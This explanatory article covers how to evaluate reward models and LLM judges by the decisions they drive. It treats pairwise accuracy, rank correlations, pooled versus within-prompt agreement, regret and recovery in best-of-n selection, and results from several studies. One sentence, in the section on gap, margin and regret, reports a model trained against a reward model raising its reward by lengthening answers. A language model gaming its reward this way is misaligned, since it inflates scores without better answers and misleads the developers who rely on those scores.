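# Testing a reward model on the decisions it drives: agreement, close options and cut-offs

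## Reward models and the decisions they make

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Developers of large language models use reward models where asking a person every time would be too slow or expensive. They can use one to pick the best of several drafts, filter training data or block an output. The best-known use is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known with ChatGPT.

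Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two groups who independently proposed in 2011 that a learning system could infer its objective from comparisons between behaviours, without a hand-written reward. Developers now usually train the reward model first, then train a system to score well on it. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this lets developers evaluate the reward model in isolation. However, such an evaluation doesn't show what happens when software acts on the scores.

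### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data are comparisons. For a prompt x there are two responses, and a labeller marks one of them as better. The labeller is often a person, though an automatic check or another language model can do the same work. To turn these verdicts into numbers, developers mostly rely on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that a labeller picks response a over response b with a probability equal to a's share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

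P(a preferred to b) = e^r(x,a) / (e^r(x,a) + e^r(x,b)) = sigmoid(r(x,a) − r(x,b)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(x,a) gives the second form. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual verdicts as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

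loss = −log sigmoid(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected)).

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 and rises to 3.05 when it trails by 3, so scoring the wrong response higher by a wide margin is penalized far more than doing so by a narrow one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually build a reward model by adding to an existing language model a small linear layer that converts its final internal state into one number.

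This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair. Both responses answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 2.1 therefore has no fixed meaning on its own.

The label also records only which response won, not by how much. Some annotators grade the strength of their preference, but Lambert notes that the common practice is to discard the grade and keep only "chosen" and "rejected". Meta's Llama 2 team tried keeping it, adding a term to the loss that required a larger gap between the two scores when the difference in quality was larger. The Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing returns. Without it, the model learns about the size of a difference indirectly, from how consistently labellers favour one kind of response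 over another.

The standard check on the result is held-out pairwise accuracy. Developers keep some labelled pairs out of training and count the share that the reward model orders as the labels do. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the exact version: accuracy is the proportion of pairs for which the sign of r(x,a) − r(x,b) matches the sign of the true difference in quality. The sign can only be −1, 0 or 1, so a correct lead of 0.001 earns as much credit as a correct lead of 10. (Rank correlation, a related measure, compares whole orderings.)

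Random guessing gets 50% on pairs. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the scorer must find the one correct response among four, so guessing gets 25%. The best scorer in the paper's results averaged 84.1 out of 100 across six domains.

### Trained reward models and prompted judges

A cheaper way to get a score is to prompt a general-purpose language model to evaluate responses. A model used this way is called a judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: a whole number from 1 to 10 for a single response, a verdict of A, B or tie on a pair, and a rating against a reference answer in the prompt. A judge needs no preference data of its own, and it can give a written rationale with its score.

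In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models do the same job as the automatic metrics, including judges, that researchers use to evaluate generated text. Both take in text and return a score for how good it is. The two research communities mostly ignore each other, and he found that fewer than 10% of the papers they cite come from the other field. Either tool can be called a "scorer".

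Standard reward models and judges that compare pairs differ in ways that affect decisions. A standard reward model scores each response without reference to the alternatives, so its scores always put a set of responses in one consistent order. A judge that compares pairs may not rank the responses consistently. It may also favour the response that comes first, or the one that comes second, and earlier work that *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reviews found that the difference in quality between the two responses affects this bias. Scoring responses one at a time removes the position bias, but if the scale has only ten whole numbers, some of sixteen responses must tie.

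Whether a trained reward model or a judge agrees better with reference labels depends on the task. Lambert reports that judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on benchmarks built for reward models. Malik and colleagues found that a trained model with 8 billion parameters came first overall, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge (84.1 against 79.5), but the judge scored higher on mathematics (89.8 against 77.6). These models date from 2025, and their ranking may well have changed since.

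### Four kinds of decision

Software uses a reward model's score by comparing it with something else and acting on the result. What it compares the score with depends on the decision.

**Picking one response.** In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Search engines do much the same when they choose the most relevant of ten documents. The result depends on how the top two responses compare. With sixteen candidates, the lower fourteen could be ranked at random and the user would get the same response, as long as they all stayed below the top two.

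**Passing or failing one output.** *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether a generated response is safe to display. The software compares the response's score with a fixed cut-off, the same for every prompt, rather than with the score of another response. The decision therefore depends on the absolute level of the score, which training on comparisons does not determine.

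**Choosing between two systems.** A developer with two versions of a model, or two checkpoints from one training run, can score the responses of both to a set of prompts and keep the version with the higher average. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's team did something similar. To save money and time, they used the reward model's scores to choose among experimental versions, and later validated only the major versions with human evaluators. Averaging over many prompts cancels errors that affect both systems alike, but not an error that favours one of them. The team warned that their reward model might be biased towards their own chatbot. When GPT-4 was the judge instead, the chatbot's win rate against ChatGPT was lower, though still above 60%.

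**Raising or lowering a probability in training.** In RLHF the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's parameters. Lambert reduces the main algorithms to multiplying the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely by a number, usually called the advantage, that measures how much better or worse the response was than expected. The adjustment raises the response's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

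The algorithms differ in how they set the expected score. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. If four responses score 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the second has an advantage of 0.9 minus 0.77, or about +0.13, so training makes it slightly more likely. If the first response had scored 1.7 instead, the average of the others would be 0.93 and the second response's advantage would be −0.03, so training would make it less likely, although its own score would still be 0.9. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and more elaborate algorithm, replaces the average with a learned prediction of the reward.

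### Gap, score margin and regret

Judging any of these decisions requires a measure of quality separate from the score. Here, q(x,y) is the true quality of response y to prompt x. In practice, testers take q from a reference label, which they compare with the scorer's output. The label can be a human rating, verified correctness or, in some studies, a stronger model's score.

The gap between two options is the absolute difference in their true quality, |q(x,a) − q(x,b)|. Options are close when the gap is small. If the only labels are right and wrong, the gap is always 0 or 1.

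The score margin is the difference between two scores, r(x,a) − r(x,b), or between one score and a cut-off. Software can read the margin but not the gap when it makes a decision, so much depends on how well the margin indicates the gap. The definition of pairwise accuracy does not require the two to match in size.

Regret is the quality lost by taking the scorer's choice instead of the best available choice:

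regret = q(x,best available) − q(x,chosen).

With two responses, the regret is zero if the scorer orders them correctly and equals the gap in q if it doesn't. Pairwise accuracy counts every wrong order equally, whatever the gap. For a choice between systems, q is average quality over the prompts. For a pass-or-fail decision, someone must also assign a value to rejecting a response, since the alternative to showing a mediocre answer may be showing nothing.

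A small change in a reward model's scores can change which answer the user sees if the scores are close. Suppose an assistant has drafted answers A and B, and the software displays whichever scores higher. A scores 0.700 and B scores 0.400. If B's score rises by 0.01, perhaps because someone retrained the reward model with a different random seed, the user still gets A. The same is true if B starts at 0.500 or 0.600. But if B starts at 0.695, the extra 0.01 raises it to 0.705 and the user gets B.

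Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers B has risen only from 49.9% to 50.1%, but the chosen answer has switched from A to B. The resulting loss in quality depends on how much better A really is. If A is better by 0.6 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, regret rises from 0 to 0.6. If A is better by 0.01, regret rises to only 0.01, and the user will never notice.

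How often a small change in score reverses a choice depends on the margins between responses' scores. Raising one response's score by 0.01 reverses one choice in 200 if the margins are spread evenly between −1 and 1, but one in ten if they are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05. Margins may well be narrow when all the candidates come from the same language model answering the same prompt, because such responses can be very similar.

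A small change in score can also flip a decision based on a cut-off or a choice between systems. Training responds more gradually, at least under RLOO, where a small difference in scores produces a small update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm popular for training reasoning models, can turn a small difference into a large update because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. With only two responses, the plain formula gives the higher-scoring one the same positive advantage whether it leads by 5 or by 0.01.

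So even when a reward model agrees well with people, its users can still be unsure about the decisions it drives, and there is some direct evidence of this. Malik and colleagues trained language models with PPO against 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but decent reward models, with scores from 49.8 to 68.5, produced language models of similar quality. Top-scoring reward models often failed to help when they were built from a different checkpoint than the language model being trained, even if both checkpoints came from the same base model. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts than the ones PPO used. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary for good RLHF but not sufficient. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which presents a set of reasoning models, likewise found that a higher score on the original RewardBench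 did not necessarily lead to a higher score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. With its smaller, 7-billion-parameter reward model, training tended to raise the reward by making the answers longer.

Part of the trouble may be the test pairs. Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when its responses differ substantially from those the reward model will score in use. The rest concerns what a count of correctly ordered pairs leaves out, above all the size of the gaps and the position of the margins.

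## What pairwise accuracy and rank correlation measure

Pairwise accuracy is closely related to Kendall's tau, a statistic that Maurice Kendall published in 1938 to measure how well two orderings agree. Take several responses to one prompt, and suppose for now that neither the scorer nor the reference labels give two of them the same value. A pair is concordant if the scorer and the labels put the same response ahead, and discordant if they don't. With C concordant pairs and D discordant ones,

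tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

Pairwise accuracy is C / (C + D), and the share of discordant pairs is 1 − accuracy. Therefore

tau = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1.

A scorer that orders 75% of pairs correctly has a tau of 0.5, and a scorer that guesses has a tau of about 0. Reporting tau alongside pairwise accuracy adds no information.

Spearman's rho compares ranks. If d is the difference between a response's rank by score and its rank by quality, then for n responses without ties

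rho = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rho squares each difference in rank, so one response that is four places out of position lowers rho more than four responses that are each one place out.

Pearson's r uses the scores and the quality values themselves:

r = Σ(s − s̄)(q − q̄) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(q − q̄)²),

where s is a response's score, q is its true quality, and s̄ and q̄ are the averages. It reaches 1 only if the points lie on a rising straight line.

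Much of the debate over these coefficients comes from machine translation, where researchers have long tested automatic metrics (scorers for translated text) against human ratings. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) recommends Pearson's r, partly because it is more sensitive than a rank correlation. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows a drawback of that sensitivity. Pearson's r was higher for a noisy metric that roughly followed a straight line than for a metric that ordered everything perfectly along a curve, while Kendall's tau ranked the two the other way round. Adding a single extreme point to the noisy metric's data gave it an r of 0.99.

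### Equal agreement, unequal losses

Suppose five responses to a prompt, A to E, have true quality 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. One scorer ranks them correctly except that it puts B above A. Another's only mistake is to put E above D. Each scorer gets one of the ten pairs wrong.

| | A and B swapped | D and E swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.9 | 0.9 |
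| Regret when the software keeps one response | 0.4 | 0 |

If the software keeps the highest-scoring response, swapping A and B gives the user a response worth 0.6 instead of 1.0. Swapping D and E doesn't affect the user, who sees neither of them in either case.

In a more extreme case, a scorer that puts A first but reverses the other four gets only 40% of pairs right, which is worse than guessing, yet still picks the best response. Conversely, a scorer that orders fifteen of sixteen responses perfectly but puts the worst one on top gives the user the worst response. It still gets 105 of 120 pairs right, for an accuracy of 87.5% and a tau of 0.75.

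Pearson's r does account for the size of differences, but it doesn't measure how good the choice is. If the scorer gives A to E the scores 0.61, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, r is 0.84 and the software picks A. If A and B swap scores, the software picks B, and r falls only to 0.81 while regret rises from 0 to 0.4.

To measure the choice itself, Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, uses two quantities. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the scorer's pick is the response that the reference labels rate best. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the scorer's picks obtain:

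recovery = (average q of the scorer's picks − average q of random picks) / (average q of the best responses − average q of random picks).

Recovery is 100% for a scorer that always finds the best response, 0% for one that does only as well as random choice, and negative for one that does worse. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the scorer's average regret to the average regret of random choice.

In the example, a random pick is worth 0.56 on average, so a scorer can gain at most 0.44. The scorer that swaps A and B has a tau of 0.8 but gains only 0.04, a recovery of 9%. The scorer that swaps D and E has a recovery of 100%.

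Top-1 accuracy doesn't measure how much worse a wrong pick is than the best option. If A's quality were 0.61 instead of 1.0, picking B would still count as a failure, but the regret would be 0.01 and recovery would be 92%.

### Ties

The simple relation between tau and accuracy does not hold when there are ties, which are common. In the expert translation ratings that Deutsch and colleagues analysed, up to 53% of the pairs for a language combination had equal human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Metrics made by prompting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave both translations the same score in roughly half to two-thirds of pairs.

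Statisticians have proposed several versions of tau to deal with this. The common one, tau-b, is

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_q)(C + D + T_s)),

where T_q counts the pairs that tie only in the labels and T_s those that tie only in the scores. It gives no credit for correctly finding two responses equal. Deutsch and colleagues propose a pairwise accuracy that does: the share of all pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly ties.

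Their example has six items with labels 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which misorders one of the fifteen pairs. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives different scores to four equal items (oversensitivity). Tau-b is almost the same for the two metrics, at 0.78 and 0.77, but the new accuracy is 93% for the first and 60% for the second. Ranking the first metric higher makes sense if the goal is to describe the whole set. If the goal is to pick one item and higher labels are better, the second metric should rank higher, because it gives its top score to the best item, while the first gives its top score to the runner-up.

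Ties can also inflate an average. When a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau-b is undefined for that sentence, which is usually left out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded a leading metric's scores into a few buckets, close translations tied, many difficult sentences dropped out, and the reported correlation rose by a wide margin. A tester who averages tau over prompts should therefore report how many prompts the average includes.

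### Pooling responses to different prompts

A test normally covers many prompts. The tester can compute a correlation for each prompt and average the results, or pool all the responses and compute one correlation. *Ties Matter* calls these "group-by-item" and "no-grouping", and also lists a version that groups by the system that produced the text. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) compared twelve combinations of grouping and coefficient. Any two combinations ranked the tested metrics differently, and the rankings differed more when the groupings were different.

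Pooling responses from different prompts can hide a scorer's failure to pick the better response to every prompt. Suppose an easy prompt has two responses of quality 0.9 and 0.8, and a hard prompt has two of quality 0.3 and 0.2. A scorer gives the first pair 0.8 and 0.9, and the second pair 0.2 and 0.3. It ranks the worse response higher for both prompts, but Pearson's r between score and quality over the four responses is 0.95.

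To see why, write each score as the average score for its prompt plus a deviation from that average, and do the same for quality:

s(x,y) = m_s(x) + e_s(x,y)

q(x,y) = m_q(x) + e_q(x,y)

The covariance of s and q then expands into four terms. Two of them multiply a prompt average by a deviation. The deviations for any one prompt sum to zero, so these two terms vanish and leave

Cov(s,q) = Cov(m_s, m_q) + Cov(e_s, e_q).

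This is the law of total covariance. The term with the prompt averages is the between-prompt part, which is positive if the scorer tends to give higher average scores on prompts whose responses are better on average. The term with the deviations is the within-prompt part, which is positive if the scorer tends to give higher scores to the better responses within a prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviations of s and q turns the covariance into a correlation. If b_s and b_q are the shares of the variance in scores and in quality that lie between prompts,

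r = r_between × √(b_s × b_q) + r_within × √((1 − b_s)(1 − b_q)).

In the four-response example, 97% of the variance lies between the prompts. The correlation is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × (−1), or about 0.95.

When software picks among responses to one prompt, it compares m_s(x) + e_s(x,1) with m_s(x) + e_s(x,2) and so on. The prompt average m_s(x) is the same in every sum, so only the deviations e_s determine which response wins. The between-prompt part of the correlation therefore has no effect on the choice. It follows, as Landesberg states formally, that for any pooled correlation strictly between 0 and 1, one can construct data with any recovery from 0% to 100%.

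Another reason to distrust a pooled correlation for a standard reward model is that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves an additive constant undetermined for each prompt, so some of the differences between prompt averages may be arbitrary results of training. Changing those constants would change the pooled r without changing which response is chosen for any prompt.

Pooling has the same effect on Kendall's tau. Five thousand prompts with four responses each make 20,000 responses and about 200 million pairs. Only 30,000 of those pairs, or 0.015%, are between responses to the same prompt.

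*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes "sentinel" translation metrics from a 2024 competition. Two of them don't use the translation being scored, only the source text or a reference translation, so every translation of a given sentence gets the same score. These two metrics can't rank translations of the same sentence, but they can still earn a positive pooled correlation if their scores track how hard each sentence is to translate.

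Pairwise accuracy on pairs from the same prompt avoids this, because the prompt average cancels within each pair. It still depends on how many of the pairs are easy.

### A judge on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg measured how much pooled agreement can diverge from good choices in practice. The data were 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous chatbots, with five responses to each prompt. Two responses came from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with identical instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, one from a larger Llama model with 405 billion parameters, and a deliberately bad one from the 70B model. The main test simulated best-of-4 selection among the four responses left after removing the bad one. According to the preprint, the judge was GPT-5, which scored each response separately from 0 to 100. The reference label was a quality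 score between 0 and 1 that came with the data.

The judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the labels over all the responses, and 0.27 within prompts. The judge found the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Its picks removed 21.0% of the regret of random choice (the recovery), with a 95% confidence interval from 18.9% to 23.3%.

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. With these figures, the formula above splits the global r of 0.47 into about 0.41 from differences between prompts and 0.06 from differences within them. Global r would still have been about 0.41 if the judge's scores had carried no information about which response to a prompt was better. It would have reached only 0.63 if the scores' deviations from their prompt means had correlated perfectly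 with those of the labels.

Ties made the choices worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of pairs, though only 16.1% of pairs had equal labels. On 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score, so the software picked among them at random. Most of the 21% recovery must therefore come from ruling out one or two weaker responses before the random draw. Among pairs that neither the judge nor the labels tied, the judge was right 67.6% of the time. If each tie counts as half right, the figure is 55.2%.

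The judge often gave several responses to one prompt the same score, which seems to be a greater problem than the coarseness of its 20-level scale. Twenty levels should be enough. In a separate calculation that held the amount of noise fixed, Landesberg found a recovery of 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five.

If quality and scores within a prompt both follow a standard normal distribution, with correlation ρ and no ties, recovery is exactly ρ. A response with score s then has an expected quality of ρ × s, so the response with the highest score has an expected quality of ρ times the expected highest score. The expected highest score equals the expected highest quality, because scores and quality have the same distribution. By this benchmark, the judge should have recovered about 27%. Landesberg attributes the six-point shortfall to ties and to noise that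 doesn't fit the normal model.

Landesberg also ran five judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Global r | Within-prompt r | Pairwise ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

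Global r was higher than within-prompt r for every judge, and recovery was within about six percentage points of within-prompt r. But global r ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did, and within-prompt r did not. GPT-4.1-mini had a higher within-prompt r than Claude Sonnet 4 but lower recovery. Global r may therefore still be useful for comparing judges on one fixed set of responses, but a global r of 0.47 or 0.59 overstates how well a judge chooses.

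Comparisons across different sets of responses are much riskier. When Landesberg put the deliberately bad answers back, GPT-5's global r rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its accuracy on untied pairs from 67.6% to 88.2%. These gains came from the easy comparisons with the bad answers, 98.2% of which the judge got right. It was no better at separating the four ordinary responses. Recovery also rose, from 21.0% to 67.2%, so a decision-focused test can overstate a scorer's quality just as badly if its candidates are easier to tell apart than the ones in use.

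The gap between global and within-prompt r was smaller on a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, where each response was labelled right or wrong. Only 30% of the variance in the labels lay between problems, so differences between problems could inflate global r less. Global r was 0.38, within-prompt r was 0.30 and recovery was 30%.

Within-prompt r doesn't determine recovery either. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, within-prompt r was 0.63 and recovery was 86.7%. On 300 prompts from HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated responses with two per prompt, r was 0.62 but recovery was only 49.5%. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes useful at a within-prompt r of about 0.4, or roughly 50% recovery. That threshold is best treated as a rough guide to one dataset. The same calculation gives 25% recovery at an r of 0.17, yet the main judge recovered only 21.0% with an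 r of 0.27.

### Attempts to improve the choices

One of the remedies Landesberg tried was isotonic calibration, which uses some labelled responses to fit a curve from scores to quality that never falls. Across the five judges, it raised global r by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. Such a curve can merge neighbouring scores into ties, but it can't put a lower-scoring response above a higher-scoring one. Even within-prompt r rose by 10%, because Pearson's r depends on the spacing of scores as well as their order. A version that also accounted for response length raised recovery by 2.6 points, but accuracy on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points. Landesberg attributes this to length breaking many ties without reliably favouring the better response.

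Asking the judge to compare two responses directly worked much better, at least when there were only two. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. For 3,662 of the pairs, separate scores had tied although the labels differed. The direct comparison named a winner in nearly all of these cases and was right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could detect many differences that its separate scores had concealed. (The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, which raised the recovery figures.)

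The improvement did not carry over to a stricter best-of-4 test, in which the judge compared every response with every other. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% this way on 100 prompts, against 26.2% with separate scores, and used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). GPT-5 recovered 68.6% on 40 prompts, against 79.8% with separate scores. Limiting the comparisons to four per prompt helped both models a little, but they still recovered less than with separate scores.

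An earlier best-of-4 analysis gave the opposite result, with recovery rising from 20.7% to 51.3%, but it reused comparisons from the 7,000 pairs, and almost no prompt had all six comparisons. The stricter test better indicates how a full tournament would perform, though it used only 40 prompts. GPT-5's separate scores recovered 79.8% in the stricter test but 21.0% in the main test, and the preprint doesn't explain the difference.

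Another approach is to let the judge decide most prompts and route the doubtful ones to a more reliable and expensive scorer. The obvious sign of doubt is a small margin between the judge's top two scores. With a budget for routing a quarter of the prompts, choosing them at random gave an average quality of 0.795, and choosing those with the smallest margins gave 0.796. The best possible choice would have given 0.834.

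Landesberg explains the result using the value of sending a prompt, which is the probability that the judge has picked wrongly times the quality lost when it has. The judge was right slightly more often when its margin was larger, but its mistakes then tended to lose more quality, and the two effects nearly cancelled. A simpler explanation from the same data is that the margin was zero on 99% of prompts, so it could hardly be used to tell them apart. We can therefore infer little from the result about a reward model with continuous scores.

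More explicit measures of uncertainty did better than the margin. Landesberg asked the judge for a 95% confidence interval with each score and routed the prompts with the widest intervals. This captured 26% of the gain that perfect routing would have brought, compared with 5% for the margin on the same 500 prompts. The intervals were too narrow, containing the right value only 74% of the time, but their relative widths were informative. Scoring each response five times and measuring the spread predicted the gain about as well as the interval widths did.

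Averaging five scores per response also improved the choices themselves. It cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29% and raised the share of correct picks from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two responses when they were close gave 51.0% correct picks, with 7.7 calls to the judge per prompt instead of 20. In a test on 300 prompts, accuracy fell from 39% to 35% when the judge was asked to reason step by step before scoring.

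### How far to trust the figures

Landesberg's study is a single-author preprint, and most of its detailed results come from one set of prompts. In the main test, the four responses came from differently configured systems, whereas best-of-n usually draws all its candidates from one model. A pilot tested that case with four responses from Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2's scores as the labels. Global r was 0.70, within-prompt r was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. That would be a very poor result if it held up, but the pilot had only 24 prompts.

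The reference labels are also only proxies for quality, and they may not be human judgements. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) appears to use the same prompts and the same five sources of responses. Its reference scores came from GPT-5, and its judge was the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano. The later preprint names the same version of GPT-5 as its judge and gives its temperature as 0, the least random setting, but Landesberg and Narayan report that they couldn't run it at that setting. So the 0.47 may measure how well one model's scores agree with another's, or even with a second set from the same model.

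The algebra is the same whoever made the labels, so agreement about prompts can raise a pooled correlation without improving any choice. But the sizes of the effects, including the 21% recovery, need confirmation with human ratings and with repeated responses from one model.

### Ranking whole systems

Global agreement is the right measure when the decision is about whole systems. A scorer that can't reliably pick the better of two responses may still identify the better of two systems, because averaging over many prompts reduces random error. If the errors on single responses are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in the average over 5,000 prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.003.

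In machine translation, for example, an old metric called BLEU counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Wei reports that for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 when each data point was a system's average, and below 0.5 when each was a single sentence. He suggests that a metric of this kind may penalise bad output without being able to tell average output from good. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar finding, published by Novikova and colleagues in 2017, for other kinds of generated text. Metrics based on word overlap were poor at telling medium-quality output from high-quality output, but better at identifying systems that performed badly.

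The most direct test is whether each system's average score agrees with its average quality. A pooled r over single responses is a rougher guide. If all the systems answered the same prompts, the prompt averages cancel when the tester compares systems, as they do when software compares responses to the same prompt. Between-prompt agreement matters more directly if the systems answered different prompts, or if one cut-off applies to all of them.

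The annual WMT competition for translation metrics scores metrics on both tasks. Its official measure for ranking systems in 2024 and 2025 was soft pairwise accuracy. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that this measure uses the p-values of comparisons between systems, calculated once from the human scores and once from the metric's scores. It therefore reflects both which system wins and how clearly it wins.

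GPT-4.1-nano did well at ranking systems but poorly at choosing among responses. Using its raw scores, Landesberg and Narayan put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the right order on average. Landesberg later tested the same model as a judge for choosing among responses, with GPT-5.2's scores as the labels, and its recovery was 2%. The two tests used different labels, so the comparison only suggests that the two abilities can differ this much.

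Averaging does not remove an error that favours one system, and such an error can be large. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated the judge on responses from an ordinary version of Llama and then applied it to the deliberately unhelpful one. The calibrated scores for the unhelpful system were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

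## Choices between close options

Choosing the worse of two responses loses only the difference in quality between them, so we might expect mistakes between close options to be harmless. This has been proved for scorers whose errors are all small.

Suppose every score lies within e of the response's true quality, and A is better than B by a gap g. Then A's score is at least q(A) − e and B's score is at most q(B) + e. The scorer can put B ahead only if

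q(B) + e ≥ q(A) − e,

which rearranges to g ≤ 2e. The scorer therefore never misorders a pair whose gap exceeds 2e, and misordering any other pair costs at most 2e.

The average regret depends on how common small gaps are. Suppose that for every t

P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ C × t^z,

where C and z are constants that describe the pairs. A larger z means that very small gaps are rarer. Regret is at most 2e on the pairs that the scorer can get wrong and zero on the others, so

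average regret ≤ 2e × P(0 < gap ≤ 2e) ≤ C × (2e)^(1+z).

If gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then C and z are both 1. With e = 0.05, the scorer can be wrong only when the gap is 0.1 or less, which is true of 10% of pairs. The formula gives a maximum regret of 0.01. The exact maximum is 0.005, because those pairs have an average gap of 0.05 and make up 10% of the total. Random choice would have a regret of 0.25, so recovery is at least 98%.

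Even an average regret of 0.005 is a pessimistic estimate, since it would require the scorer to misorder every pair that its error range allows. If its errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, it misorders about 1.7% of pairs and its average regret is about 0.0004.

The proof still works if a constant is added to all the scores for a prompt, because the constant cancels. It requires scores and quality to be in the same units, so a reward model's scores may need rescaling first. The proof also extends to best-of-n. The chosen response is at most 2e worse than the best one, and the choice can be wrong only if the runner-up is within 2e of the best. Drawing more responses tends to bring the runner-up closer to the best, which makes wrong picks more common, but the quality lost in a wrong pick is still at most 2e.

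Low regret doesn't prove that a scorer is useful, though. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, a scorer with e = 0.05 could get every pair wrong and its regret would average only 0.05. Random choice would have a lower average regret, 0.025.

### Action gaps in reinforcement learning

The condition on small gaps comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state and chooses an action. Amir-massoud Farahmand introduced it in 2011, drawing on a similar condition in the theory of classification. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014), in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, define the action gap for a state with two actions as

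|Q(x,1) − Q(x,2)|,

where Q(x,a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state x and then follows its current policy (its rule for choosing actions). With a large gap, a mistake is costly but less likely. With a small gap, a mistake is more likely but cheap. Every problem meets the condition with z = 0 and C = 1, but the bound on regret is then just 2e. The bound improves on this only when very small gaps are rare enough for z to be above 0.

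Farahmand and colleagues also use the gap to train better policies. Their method estimates the value of each action in a sample of states, then looks for the policy that best matches the higher-valued actions, weighting each mismatch by the estimated gap. An ordinary classifier would count every mismatch equally, as pairwise accuracy does, which they warn "may lead to surprisingly bad policies". Suppose no available policy can get both of two states right, and the gap is 1 in the first state and 0.01 in the second. The weighted count favours getting the first state right, while a plain count of mistakes gives no reason to prefer either.

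The same weighting turns a count of misordered pairs into regret. For N pairs of responses,

average regret = (sum of the gaps on misordered pairs) / N.

### When a close call is costly

The proof assumes a limit on the scorer's largest error, but a developer is more likely to know its average error, which gives a much weaker guarantee. When the scorer wrongly picks B over A, the sizes of its errors on A and B must add up to at least the gap between them. Average regret can therefore be as high as twice the average error, or 0.10 if the average error is 0.05.

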